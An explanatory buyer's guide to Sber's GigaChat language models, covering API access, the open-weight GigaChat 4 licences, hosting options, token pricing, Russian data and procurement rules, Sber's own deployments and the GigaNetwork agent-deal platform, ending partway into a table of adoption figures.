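# How Sber sells GigaChat to businesses and government bodies

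## What GigaChat is and how customers get access to it

GigaChat is a family of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and can answer questions, write documents and code, and carry out tasks. Sber, Russia's largest bank, develops GigaChat. The Russian state controls Sber through the National Wealth Fund, which holds 50% plus one voting share, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026).

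The public can use the models for free in a chat app, the GigaChat assistant. Companies and public bodies often want a model that works inside their own software. Sber's *GigaChat API*, a short introduction for developers, gives the examples of improving a search function, picking out the important parts of work chats, and clarifying the status of an order.

The United States has placed Sber under blocking sanctions, which generally forbid people and companies in the US to do business with it, including by opening a paid GigaChat account. Faisal advises anyone in the US to check the sanctions rules before downloading even the models Sber gives away. Buyers in other countries need to check their own governments' rules. Russian companies and public bodies can still buy GigaChat.

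### From a closed test to open sale

Sber began testing GigaChat in April 2023. Testers had to join a closed channel on the messaging app Telegram, Russian Search News reported. In September 2023 Sber opened a GigaChat bot on Telegram to everyone. Users could use it without an invitation or a Sber ID, the bank's login for its online services, according to www1.ru (2023).

Businesses had to apply to Sber for access to the API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model and receives the answer. Sber's *Integration*, a documentation page from December 2023, describes the procedure. Only companies and sole traders could apply. They sent a form through Sber's developer site, and a sales manager contacted them within five working days to sign a contract. They paid for their usage afterwards.

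The Ministry of Digital Development added GigaChat to its register of Russian software on 14 December 2023, according to *GEN AI для бизнеса в современных реалиях*, an undated set of slides with a Sber sales contact. Russian procurement rules favour software on the register, so the entry helps Sber sell to government.

By March 2025, the API offered models in three sizes: Lite, Pro and MAX (GigaChat team, *GigaChat Family*, 2025). In April 2025, Sber opened GigaChat 2.0 to all users of the assistant, according to www1.ru's *Sber launches updated GigaChat 2.0 neural network for all users* (2025).

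Sber has also published open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run under a licence. An early release was ruGPT-3.5, the model underlying the first GigaChat. Prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model* reported that it came under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Three small GigaChat models followed on the same terms, while Sber kept its stronger models for the API.

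That changed in November 2025, when Sber released the weights of flagship models, including GigaChat Ultra Preview (Hipolito, 2025, *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*). GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July 2026, free in the assistant and open to developers (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). A customer with enough hardware could now run Sber's best model without paying Sber for it, leaving only computing power and support to buy.

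### GigaChat 4 and its two licences

On 26 November 2026, Sber presented the flagship GigaChat 4 and the much smaller GigaChat 4 37B at AI Journey, its annual conference. Sber is selling the flagship as an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as search, files and program code. It can work for several hours without a person stepping in, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), which draws on information from Sber. It can take in a million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) at once, which is 2,000 to 2,500 pages.

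Sber's technical report shows that GigaChat 4 is much better at programming than GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software faults, was 80.89%, up from 64.70% (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, the score rose from 30.30% to 71.26%, ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek 4.1 and behind the French model Mistral 4 Large.

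Other results were weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 23.91% and DeepSeek 4.1 scored 43.42%. Faisal points to DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, where GigaChat 4 scored 35.40% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74.34%. A buyer who wants a model to program unattended for hours should give the DeepSWE result some weight, because it is the closest of these tests to what Sber advertises.

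The two models have different licences:

- **GigaChat 4** comes under the MIT licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products.
- **GigaChat 4 37B** comes under a special licence that lets individuals use it free for non-commercial purposes.

The difference matters because the flagship needs much more hardware. It has 708 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Antipov reports that Sber suggests running the compressed version on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The uncompressed version needs four such servers, while the 37B model runs on a single H100.

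So companies may freely use the model that needs 16 expensive processors, but the free licence for the model that needs only one does not cover them. Sber nevertheless recommends that companies install the 37B model inside their own networks in *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026), a paid article on the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N. Sber gives no terms for installation there, but promises businesses access through Cloud.ru, its cloud company.

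### What happens in one API request

Two documentation pages, Sber's *Authorization* and Sber's *API Reference*, set out the exchange between a customer's software and the model.

1. The customer creates a project on Sber's developer site and receives a Client ID and a Client Secret. These work like a username and password for a program. Sber displays the secret only once.
2. The customer's software sends these credentials to Sber's authorisation server, with a unique request number and a code for the type of account. The server returns an access token, a long string of characters that works as a temporary pass. It expires after 30 minutes.
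3. The software sends the actual request to a different address and attaches the access token. The request names a model and contains the messages that the model should answer. It can also contain settings, such as the maximum length of the answer or how much randomness to allow in it.
4. Sber's system checks that the access token is still valid, that the customer has a subscription and that the request is in the right format. If so, the model's answer comes back.
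5. With the answer comes a count of the text tokens used. Sber's sample shows 18 tokens for the prompt and 68 for the reply, 86 in total.

The 30-minute limit reduces the harm a stolen access token can do. Sber advises customers to check the token's remaining time before each request and to ask for a new token when less than a minute is left.

GigaChat processes each request separately, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the customer's software has to send the relevant earlier messages again. These add to the token count, and since Sber bills by the token, a long conversation costs more per question than a short one. Customers can use a separate API call to count the tokens in a text before sending it to the model.

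### Account types and the Russian certificate

Sber's API no longer serves only customers with a signed contract. GigaChain's *GigaChat Python SDK*, the guide to a free software package for connecting to GigaChat, lists three types of account:

- an individual account, which the package assumes unless the customer chooses another
- a prepaid business account, where the customer pays first and can check the remaining balance through the API
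- a postpaid business account, where the customer uses the service first and pays later, as in 2023.

A business has to name its account type explicitly, because the credentials for one type do not open another.

Developers usually also have to change their certificate settings before a program can connect to GigaChat, a step that those used to other suppliers may not expect. When a program connects to a secure internet address, it checks a digital certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. It accepts the certificate only if it already trusts the authority behind it. The Russian Ministry of Digital Development issues the certificates for GigaChat's servers, and most systems do not trust the ministry's root certificate by default, according to *GigaChat* by LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to models from many suppliers.

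The customer can download the root certificate from Gosuslugi, the federal portal for public services, and point the GigaChat package to the file. Installing the certificate in the operating system may not be enough, because Python programs typically keep their own list of trusted authorities. Pointing only the package to the file is also more cautious, because the setting affects only GigaChat connections. If the whole computer trusts the root certificate, it will accept any website certificate signed by the same authority.

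Developers can instead turn the check off. GigaChain advises against this for live systems, since the software could not then detect an impostor between itself and Sber.

### Four ways to run the model

Sber's own API is one of four routes to GigaChat. They differ mainly in who handles the customer's text.

| Route | Who runs the servers | Who can see the text | Who maintains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
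| Sber's API | Sber | Sber | Sber |
| Cloud.ru's model catalogue | Cloud.ru | Cloud.ru | Cloud.ru, with new versions from Sber |
| On-premises installation | The customer | The customer, and any support staff it lets in | The supplier and the customer, as their contract provides |
| Open weights | The customer, or a host it hires | The customer and that host | The customer |

**Sber's API** requires the least work from the customer's technical staff. Sber updates the models, and a customer can either use the latest version automatically or specify a particular one. Using the latest version is convenient, but the answers may change when Sber replaces the model, so an organisation that has tested its system carefully may prefer to specify a version.

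**Cloud.ru** offers GigaChat in a catalogue called Evolution Foundation Models, where Sber sent business customers when it launched GigaChat 4. The catalogue's interface follows the format of OpenAI's API, which many developers already use. A company with software written for that format can start or stop using GigaChat by changing little more than the address, the key and the model name.

**On-premises installation** puts the model on servers the customer controls, so text need not leave the organisation. Sber sells a corporate version, GigaChat Enterprise, which can come with the servers. Other firms also sell installations. Astra, a Russian software company, offers hardware, installation and technical support in a leaflet that lists GigaChat 2 Lite among the models. That model is now well behind Sber's newest. An installed model does not change until someone replaces it, so buyers should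 check whether the contract includes new versions.

**Open weights** give the customer the most control but also the most work. The customer downloads them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and loads them with free software such as SGLang or vLLM. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, published under Sber's account name on that site, gives instructions for starting a server on the customer's own machines to receive requests. GigaChat 4 works in the same way and also supports the OpenAI format. Sber does not need to know that the customer is using the model. The MIT licence gives the customer no right to support, and the customer is responsible for repairs, security and upgrades.

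People who only want to experiment can use GigaPlatform AI Studio, a free website for private users that Sber launched in October 2026. They can compare GigaChat models, connect their own documents and assemble an agent from ready-made blocks without programming. Users log in with a Sber ID, according to В городе N's *Сбер запустил платформу GigaPlatform AI Studio для проверки ИИ-гипотез и создания агентов* (2026), another of Sber's paid articles. Sber has promised to let developers get API keys there later. The studio suits an employee testing an idea, but an organisation would still need one of the four routes to put a system into service.

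### Content moderation

In *GEN AI для бизнеса в современных реалиях*, Sber advertises a built-in content moderation module that customers can configure. The document does not list the subjects the module blocks or the settings customers can change.

The GigaChat programming package has an option, "profanity_check", that turns on a filter for obscene language. It is unset by default. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, includes the option in a request only if the customer has set it. Otherwise Sber's server applies whatever its default is. A customer who needs the filter, for example for a service that children use, should therefore set it explicitly and test the result. The option may not control any other moderation on Sber's side.

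Sber's server-side moderation does not apply to customers who run the open weights themselves, because their text never passes through Sber's servers. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the MIT licence allows customers to retrain GigaChat 4 to remove that behaviour. Sber has also published a base version, which has not had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse. Customers who want any other filter have to build it themselves.

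It is less clear whether on-premises installations include the moderation module. Sber's slides list the module and installation on a client's servers as separate selling points, and whether they come together may depend on the contract. A public body that plans to offer GigaChat to citizens should settle this before it signs, along with who can change the settings afterwards.

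## Prices and the promise that data stay in Russia

Suppliers often set two prices per token: one for input, the text a customer sends, and a higher one for output, the model's answer.

### Prices by model

In July 2026 Cloud.ru began selling GigaChat 3.5 Ultra at 96 roubles per million input tokens and 289 roubles per million output tokens, CNews reported. In September it added GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning at the same price, according to CNews' *Cloud.ru открыл бизнесу доступ к новой модели GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning* (2026). The same question may still cost more on the Reasoning model, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and suppliers usually bill those steps as output.

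The older Lite and Pro models have become much cheaper. Nodul, a Russian platform for building AI agents, compared their prices in October 2025 and August 2026. Сарычева, in *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» снизили стоимость ИИ-генераций*, gives Nodul's figures per thousand tokens, which the table converts to prices per million.

| Model | Date of price | Roubles per million tokens | Price in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
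| GigaChat Lite | August 2026 | 65 | 200 |
| GigaChat Pro | August 2026 | 500 | 1,500 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Cloud.ru) | July 2026 | 96 input, 289 output | not yet on sale |
| GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning (Cloud.ru) | September 2026 | 96 input, 289 output | not yet on sale |

Even after the cut, Pro costs more than the newer and stronger Ultra. A company that connected to Pro in 2025 and has not checked prices since may be overpaying.

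All these prices predate GigaChat 4, so buyers should not assume that the new flagship costs the same.

### What a help desk would pay

Suppose a company's help desk handles 10,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Cloud.ru's July price for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the daily cost is:

- 20 million input tokens at 96 roubles per million: 1,920 roubles
- 5 million output tokens at 289 roubles per million: 1,445 roubles
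- total: 3,365 roubles, or about 101,000 roubles in 30 days.

Each request costs about a third of a rouble. Output makes up a fifth of the tokens but 43% of the bill, so limiting the length of answers is an easy way to save. These figures assume one call to the model per request, but an agent that searches a database, drafts a reply and then checks it may make several.

Yandex, the Russian search and technology company, is an obvious alternative supplier. Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio pricing policy* (2025) lists its prices in dollars without VAT, as of 24 December 2025. Sostav's *Российские компании переплачивают за ИИ до девяти раз* (2026) reports a second Nodul study, in which 10 million input and 2 million output tokens of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 4,000 roubles through Yandex in November 2026. The help desk uses twice that input and two and a half times that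 output, so it would pay between 8,000 and 10,000 roubles a day.

| Model | Date of price | Help desk's cost per day, roubles |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Lite | August 2026 | 1,625 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Cloud.ru) | July 2026 | 3,365 |
| YandexGPT Lite | December 2025 | about 3,400 |
| YandexGPT Pro 5.1, at a 50% discount | December 2025 | about 6,800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Yandex) | November 2026 | 8,000 to 10,000 |
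| GigaChat Pro | August 2026 | 12,500 |
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | December 2025 | about 13,700 |

The dollar prices use Nodul's exchange rate of 82 roubles to the dollar. Yandex bills its Russian customers from a separate rouble price list, so what they pay will differ somewhat. Nodul's two GigaChat figures are based on a single price for input and output.

On these numbers, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra costs about as much as Yandex's smallest model and much less than Yandex's larger models. However, models split text into tokens differently. In Yandex's own example, the same Russian request takes 164 tokens on YandexGPT Pro 5.1 and 248 on the Chinese model Qwen3 235B. A buyer should run a sample of real requests through each supplier's token counter before comparing prices.

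The size of the recent price cuts is also in dispute. Nodul found that YandexGPT Pro 5.1 was 33% cheaper than the previous version. *"Сбер" и "Яндекс" резко понизили стоимость ИИ-генерации* (Миронов, 2026) reports that the Russian companies say their prices fell much further than Nodul calculated. In Yandex's case the discount probably explains the difference, because Pro 5.1 costs exactly a third less than Pro 5 on the December list before the discount and two thirds less after it.

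### Comparison with foreign models

Restrictions keep most Russian companies from buying foreign models directly, so they buy them through Russian platforms. Nodul found that these platforms charge 1.6 to 9 times the international price. It priced 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which it equates to one to three days of a developer's work with a coding agent. The same number of tokens on GigaChat 3.5 Ultra would cost 1,538 roubles at Cloud.ru's July price.

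| Model | Through a Russian platform, roubles | Abroad, roubles |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 1,538 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 4,000 | 443 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7,120 | 3,280 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7,120 | 3,280 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14,239 | 6,560 |

Вячеслав Валькович of the cloud company ITGlobal.com told Коммерсантъ that Russian platforms have to cover international payments, commissions, taxes, paperwork and the cost of arranging access (*Российские компании переплачивают в девять раз за использование зарубежных ИИ*, 2026). GigaChat has none of the cross-border costs, so its price advantage depends partly on the restrictions. At the international price, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs less than a third as much as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and it did far better than even GigaChat 4 on long software projects.

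Competition inside Russia is also pushing prices down. On 27 November 2026 Cloud.ru cut its night prices for four models, Коммерсантъ reported in *Cloud.ru ввел пониженные ночные тарифы и подписку на языковые модели* (2026). Between 22:00 and 07:00 Moscow time, the price of tokens generated by Qwen3.5-397B falls from 890 to 260 roubles, apparently per million. This is slightly below GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's output price, so work that can wait until night, such as summarising a day's complaints, may now be cheaper on a Chinese model offered by Sber's cloud company than on GigaChat.

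Cloud.ru also introduced monthly subscriptions at 2,400, 12,000 and 24,000 roubles. They cover DeepSeek V4.1 Flash up to a usage limit, after which the customer pays per token.

### Leasing a server

In May 2026, Sber began leasing servers to customers who want GigaChat on their own premises. The 36-month lease covers GigaChat Enterprise equipment with a model already installed. The first customer was a large Russian property developer, which is building a digital sales assistant, according to www1.ru's *Sber launches AI servers for lease*. The article describes the lease as having no upfront costs, but also as requiring a minimal down payment.

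Sber has not announced the monthly payment. A customer with a quote can calculate the break-even point by dividing the server's full monthly cost, including electricity and staff, by the cloud price per token.

For example, suppose a leased server costs 1 million roubles a month in total, an invented round number. The help desk pays 101,000 roubles a month by the token, so it would need about ten times as many requests, nearly 100,000 a day, before leasing became cheaper. Based on Nodul's estimate of usage, a software developer with a coding agent would spend roughly 11,000 to 32,000 roubles a month on GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. About 30 to 90 developers would therefore justify the lease, provided that the server could handle them all at once.

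A fixed payment suits an organisation with heavy, steady use and makes budgeting easier, which matters to a public body with an annual allocation. But the customer also pays for the server at night and on holidays, and commits to today's price for three years. The price of GigaChat Lite and Pro fell by two thirds in ten months, so a customer who expects similar cuts has reason to hesitate before signing.

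Renting a reserved machine in the cloud is a compromise. Yandex charges $6.20 an hour for its smallest dedicated configuration of T-pro 2.0, a model from the Russian bank T-Bank. That comes to about 366,000 roubles for a 30-day month, more than three times the help desk's bill for GigaChat. However, Yandex charges by the second and does not require a three-year lease.

### What personal data law requires

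Price is only part of Sber's offer. In *GEN AI для бизнеса в современных реалиях*, Sber advertises storage and processing of data on servers in Russia and a model "without regulatory risks". The claim about regulatory risks is overstated, because most of the legal duties fall on the customer.

Federal Law 152-FZ covers any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a phone number or the text of a complaint. It places the main duties on the operator, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a shop sends a customer's complaint to GigaChat, the shop is the operator.

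Since 2015 operators have had to use databases in Russia when they collect Russian citizens' personal data. An amendment in force since 1 July 2025 replaced this requirement with a ban on recording or storing such data in databases abroad during collection, with a few exceptions. This makes it harder to defend collecting data into a Russian and a foreign database at the same time. Separate rules apply to sending data abroad later, and the operator must first notify Roskomnadzor, the data protection regulator.

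Because GigaChat runs on Russian servers, the shop can send it the complaint without the trouble of transferring personal data abroad. The shop still needs a legal basis, which may mean the person's consent. It also needs a contract that specifies what data the supplier may process, what it may do with them and for what purpose, and that requires the supplier to keep them confidential. If personal data leak, the operator has 24 hours to notify Roskomnadzor.

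The localisation rule does not protect other kinds of secret. CNews' *Российские компании переплачивают за ИИ до девяти раз* (2026) points out that a coding agent connected to a company's repository can read source code, database structures and system settings. These may be worth more to a competitor than a list of customers, but they are generally not personal data, so only the contract and the law on trade secrets protect them.

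### What the software register proves

GigaChat is entry number 20407 in the register of Russian software. To register a product, a company has to show, among other things, that Russian owners control the rights to it. Public bodies generally may not buy foreign software when the register lists a suitable alternative.

The entry does not certify that a product is secure, or show how the supplier handles data or how accurate the model's answers are. GigaChat's entry dates from 2023, and the model has gone through several generations since then. A public buyer should check that the entry covers the exact product in the contract, especially if another firm is supplying the installation.

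### State information systems

Cloud.ru says its infrastructure meets the requirements for state information systems, the official databases and services that public bodies run. In September 2026 it said its infrastructure also meets the requirements for critical information infrastructure, a legal category that includes important systems in fields such as energy, transport and banking.

The promise that data stay in Russia is about Cloud.ru's data centres. Russian rules sort state systems into three security classes, and a system may run only on infrastructure approved for its class or a higher one. A public body should therefore ask Cloud.ru for its certificate and check that it covers the system's class. The body must also have its own system assessed, including the software that connects to GigaChat and the accounts of the staff who use it.

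The technical security requirements changed on 1 March 2026, when Order No. 117 of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) took effect. If a public body lets users type free text to an AI model, it must define which subjects they may ask about and have a way to detect unreliable answers. The order also forbids passing restricted information from a state system to the developer of an AI model, even to improve the model.

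That last rule is a problem for Sber, which both develops GigaChat and runs the API. Read literally, the order would stop a public body from sending restricted records to Sber's API, even though the servers are in Russia. An on-premises installation avoids the problem if Sber's support staff cannot see the records. Cloud.ru is a separate company within Sber's group, so it is less clear whether the rule applies to it. A public body planning to use Cloud.ru for restricted records should get FSTEC's view first.

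### Storage, access and training

Customers who hear that their data "stay in Russia" may assume the data are private. The promise raises three separate questions.

**Does the supplier store the data in Russia?** Sber promises this in its slides. Cloud.ru promises to process data in line with Russian law.

Sber's slides do not promise that the company cannot read customers' data. Encryption protects a request on its way to Sber, but Sber's system has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Cloud.ru offers Guardrails Filter to protect sensitive information. Customers should test it with invented names and account numbers before relying on it.

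The slides also contain no promise that the supplier won't train models on customer data. The customer can limit the supplier's use of personal data to answering requests by stating that purpose in the contract. For all other data, the contract needs an express ban on training.

The supplier's retention period affects both access and training, because a supplier cannot read or train on text that it has already deleted. Some foreign suppliers offer "zero data retention", a commitment not to keep requests and answers after processing. Nodul examined the public contracts of three Russian cloud providers and found that none fully guaranteed this, CNews reported. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Before sending anything confidential, a customer should get written answers on:

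- how long the supplier keeps requests and answers, including in logs and backups
- which employees and subcontractors can open them
- whether other companies in the Sber group receive them
- how quickly the supplier will report a leak, given the customer's own 24-hour deadline.

### Other ways to keep data in Russia

GigaChat's Russian rivals also offer local storage. Yandex sells its models from a Russian cloud region, and Turbo Oblako, a cloud provider in the RTK-DC group, has been adding large models to its catalogue, according to CNews' *Миллион токенов контекста и 753 млрд параметров* (2026).

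However, buying from a Russian cloud does not guarantee local processing. In July 2026 Cloud.ru began offering external models alongside the ones it runs on its own servers, CNews reported in *Cloud.ru добавил внешние языковые модели в сервис Foundation Models* (2026). Requests to an external model may leave Cloud.ru's servers, and possibly the country. A company that switches from GigaChat to a cheaper model in the same catalogue should check where the new model runs.

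Customers who run open weights on their own machines avoid the question, whether they choose GigaChat's or a Chinese competitor's.

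## Use in Sber's own services and by other companies

Sber sells GigaChat and also uses it in its own banking services. These services show what the model does for ordinary customers, though nearly all the reported results come from Sber.

### The credit-card debt assistant

Credit-card debt is hard for customers to follow. There is no fixed repayment schedule, the amount due changes every month, and it can include fees as well as interest. Each bank also has its own rules for the interest-free period. Sber puts its share of the Russian credit-card market at 54%. Sber's *AI агент по вопросам задолженности кредитных карт*, an undated set of slides, lists questions that its cardholders ask:

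- why the bank charged interest, and on which transactions
- why this month's payment is larger than last month's
- why the customer's own calculation does not match the bank's
- why less money reached the account than the customer paid in.

Sber built an AI agent on GigaChat 2 Max to gather the information for an answer, which used to take an employee a long time. The agent covers only credit cards.

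Suppose a customer withdraws 5,000 roubles in cash and is surprised to find interest on the next statement. Based on Sber's description, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The customer phones the bank or puts the question to an employee.
2. The agent gathers the details that explain the charge. Here it would need the date of the withdrawal, the interest so far and the rule that excludes cash from the interest-free period.
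3. GigaChat turns the details into an answer.
4. On a call to the bank, the agent can give the answer itself, as a virtual assistant. If an employee is handling the question, the agent works as a "co-pilot" and the employee passes the answer on.

The slides do not show whether GigaChat calculates the amounts. It would be safer for the bank's accounting system to calculate them and for GigaChat only to explain them, because language models can make arithmetic mistakes that look correct.

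Sber trained the agent on real customer enquiries and keeps training it on new ones. A company that wants to build a similar agent will need its own past enquiries and a legal basis for using them.

### What "14 times faster" leaves out

According to Sber, the agent answers on average 14 times faster than an employee. Without the agent, an answer took between six minutes and two days.

The slides do not describe how Sber calculated the average fourteenfold speedup. It would cut six minutes to about 26 seconds, which is plausible for a phone call, but it would cut two days only to nearly three and a half hours, while Sber promises answers in real time. The average may therefore come mostly from short questions, or Sber may have compared only the time an employee spends working on the answer.

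They also give no error rate or figure for how often an employee has to step in, and both could change the result a good deal. Suppose the agent takes 26 seconds on every question but passes one in five to an employee, who needs six minutes. The average rises to 98 seconds, which is less than four times faster. In co-pilot mode, the employee also needs time to read and check the answer.

Errors matter more here than in many other customer services because a customer who hears too low a figure may underpay and fall into arrears. A bank considering a similar agent should ask Sber how many answers in a checked sample were wrong and how many customers called again about the same charge.

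### Advice on benefits and investments

Sber has also built an adviser on state benefits. Russia has thousands of federal, regional and local support measures, and the rules change often. *Помогаем людям разобраться в тысячах мер господдержки*, an undated set of slides on the project, describes a service with information on 2,000 measures. The service covers people with disabilities, people in military service and combat veterans. The team planned to add eight more situations in 2026, including large families and pensioners.

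The AI handles only part of the service, answering questions about obtaining rehabilitation equipment, such as which documents a person needs and where to apply. It appears in the slides only as "AI", and the link to GigaChat comes from the file name.

In April 2025 the team tried the service with a focus group at a rehabilitation centre in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. The participants said their main problem was the lack of a single reliable source on all the measures. Their feedback supports the idea of the service but does not show how often the AI's answers are right.

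In October 2026 Sber added GigaChat to its SberInvestments app to explain why a customer's portfolio gained or lost value that day. To use the feature, customers need at least three assets (shares, bonds or funds). GigaChat identifies the securities that affected the portfolio's value most and links the changes to news, CNews reported. It draws on dozens of news sources and research from SberCIB, Sber's investment banking arm. Customers see a short summary and can open a chat to ask for more detail and check the sources.

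Finding the share that lost the most money takes only simple arithmetic, but explaining the loss is harder because a price can fall on the same day as bad news without the news being the cause. Customers are better off treating the explanation as a starting point and keeping in mind that some of the research comes from the company that runs the app. Kirill Tsarev, Sber's first deputy chairman, called the launch the first steps of a new service.

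### How much Sber earns from AI

On 12 November 2026 Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, told investors that the bank had earned about 1.5 trillion roubles from AI over the past three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). He added that generative AI, which produces text or images and includes GigaChat, does not yet pay for itself at Sber or any other company developing it.

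Most of the 1.5 trillion probably has little to do with GigaChat. A year earlier, Gref said that the total effect includes income from personalised offers, better pricing, lower credit risk and reduced costs (Interfax, *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions*, 2025). Banks can get much of this from older kinds of AI, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay. Gref said that Sber's AI spending is profitable overall because the bank started developing the technology about 15 years ago (Lenta.ru, *Греф заявил о неокупаемости генеративного ИИ во всем мире*, 2026).

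Taras Skvortsov, Sber's chief financial officer, said that GigaChat alone had an effect of almost 30 billion roubles in Sber's own processes in the first half of 2025, according to www1.ru's *Sber Earned 30 Billion Rubles from Implementing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

If the second half was similar, GigaChat brought in about 60 billion roubles that year, around 13% of the 450 billion that Sber planned to earn from all AI in 2025. This estimated revenue is also much less than Sber was spending on AI. Gref put AI investment in 2025 at 150 billion roubles and said that practically all the money in the bank's three-year plan would go to generative AI, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025).

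The table lists Sber's statements in date order. The two from June 2026 come from Независимая газета's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026) and Ведомости's *«Сбер» ожидает экономический эффект от ИИ в размере 550 млрд рублей* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Roubles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Taras Skvortsov | almost 30 billion | GigaChat in Sber's own processes, first half of 2025 |
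| November 2025 | Herman Gref | 1.4 trillion | All AI, 2024 and 2025 |
| December 2025 | Herman Gref | 550 billion | All AI, forecast for 2026 |
| June 2026 | Александр Ведяхин, first deputy chairman | about 500 billion | All AI, forecast for 2026 |
| June 2026 | Sber | 550 billion | All AI, forecast for 2026 |
| November 2026 | Herman Gref | about 1.5 trillion | All AI, past three years |

The 1.4 trillion figure does not fit the others. If Sber earned the planned 450 billion in 2025, it would have had to earn 950 billion in 2024, far more than it forecast for either of the next two years. The figure may cover a longer period than Interfax reported.

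Sber's spending figures are also hard to add up. Gref described a plan to invest 600 billion roubles from 2024 to 2026. Three weeks later, Skvortsov gave the same total for 2026 to 2028.

Gref expects the financial return on AI to worsen from 2027 to 2029 because investment will grow faster than earnings, according to Lenta.ru's *Греф предсказал снижение выгоды от внедрения ИИ* (2026). The bank intends to continue anyway, and Gref argues that Russia needs its own AI. The expected decline is a reason for customers not to count on further price cuts, since a supplier that loses money on a product may eventually raise its price.

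### Sinara and other outside companies

Sinara, an industrial group whose factories include the locomotive maker Уральские локомотивы, signed a cooperation agreement with Sber at the Innoprom 2026 trade fair. They then held a hackathon at Sber's technology centre in Yekaterinburg. About 30 people took part, including specialists from three factories and students from two universities. They proposed more than 40 uses for generative AI, according to АПИ-Урал's *Сбер и Группа Синара разработали более 40 сценариев применения GigaChat в промышленности*, a paid Sber article from August 2026.

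The article describes three of them:

- **An assistant for company data.** A manager could ask in plain language for stock levels, or for a comparison of planned and actual results, and receive a short answer with a table and a graph. The team estimates that some reports would take a minute instead of hours or days.
- **An agent for checking technical drawings.** It would do the basic checks for errors and correct formatting. A manual check takes an average of an hour and a half per document.
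- **A tool for choosing welding methods.** It would analyse a 3D model of a part, find a suitable process in a database of approved ones and calculate how much material the job needs.

The time savings are estimates for systems that do not exist yet. The welding tool is also riskier than the others because a wrong choice could weaken a part, so an engineer would need to approve each result.

Анна Салеева of Sber's Urals bank said the most promising ideas would move to a practical phase inside the companies' closed networks, which suggests on-premises installation. Many factories would have little choice, because 79% of industrial companies ban public generative AI services, according to *Корпоративный ИИ в России* (2026), a review by the Russian consultancy Strategy Partners.

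Other companies have gone further than Sinara. www1.ru reported that the property developer that leased GigaChat Enterprise servers in May 2026 had already installed them and was starting its first projects. In September the business software platform Staqflow opened to the public and added a connection to GigaChat's API, according to CNews' *Платформа Staqflow открыла публичный доступ и добавила интеграцию с GigaChat API* (2026). Staqflow's customers can therefore use GigaChat, but the connection does not show how many do.

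None of these examples includes a measured result from regular use. A buyer should ask Sber for a reference customer that has used GigaChat for several months and can compare results on the same task before and after adopting it.

### GigaNetwork and deals between agents

Sber presented GigaNetwork, a platform for AI agents that do business with other companies' agents, at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026. The agents can find suppliers, hold tenders, agree terms and follow a deal through, with bank guarantees if needed. People set the goals, decide what an agent may do and check the result, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaNetwork* (2026).

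Sber says that the platform can cut transaction costs by up to 90%. This is a best case, and a buyer should ask which costs Sber counted. For example, an agent may save most of the time spent comparing quotes without making delivery or inspection any cheaper.

Several companies took part in the first pilots, Псковская Лента Новостей's *Сбер представил платформу для автономных сделок между ИИ-агентами компаний GigaNetwork* (2026) reported:

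- The fertiliser producer ФосАгро bought electrical components from the supplier ЭТМ.
- Айсорс and Арктик Энергострой used agents to select and buy a planetary gearbox.
- Aeroflot and Sber demonstrated the automated purchase of airline tickets for employees.

The first two were purchases, while the third was a demonstration. All of them were trials.

On 27 November 2026 Sber announced that it would build GigaNetwork into GigaCowork, a platform where employees create AI agents without programming. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, chooses the documents and systems the agent may use, and decides when it must ask a person for approval. More than 2,000 companies use GigaCowork, according to Псковское агентство информации's *Тысячи российских компаний смогут заключать сделки с помощью ИИ-агентов* (2026), which draws on information from Sber. Sber gave this figure before it had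 added GigaNetwork to the platform, so it does not show how many companies make deals through GigaNetwork.

GigaNetwork uses bank identification and digital signatures so that each side can check which company the other's agent represents. Sber has an advantage here because, as a bank, it already knows its business customers. However, the platform would also handle companies' prices and negotiating limits. Before letting an agent negotiate, a company should find out who at Sber can see this information, especially if it borrows from Sber or competes with one of its businesses.

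### Sber's adoption figures

Sber's announcements count several different things, as the table shows.

| Date | Speaker | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Herman Gref | hundreds in use, over 1,000 in development | AI assistants inside Sber |
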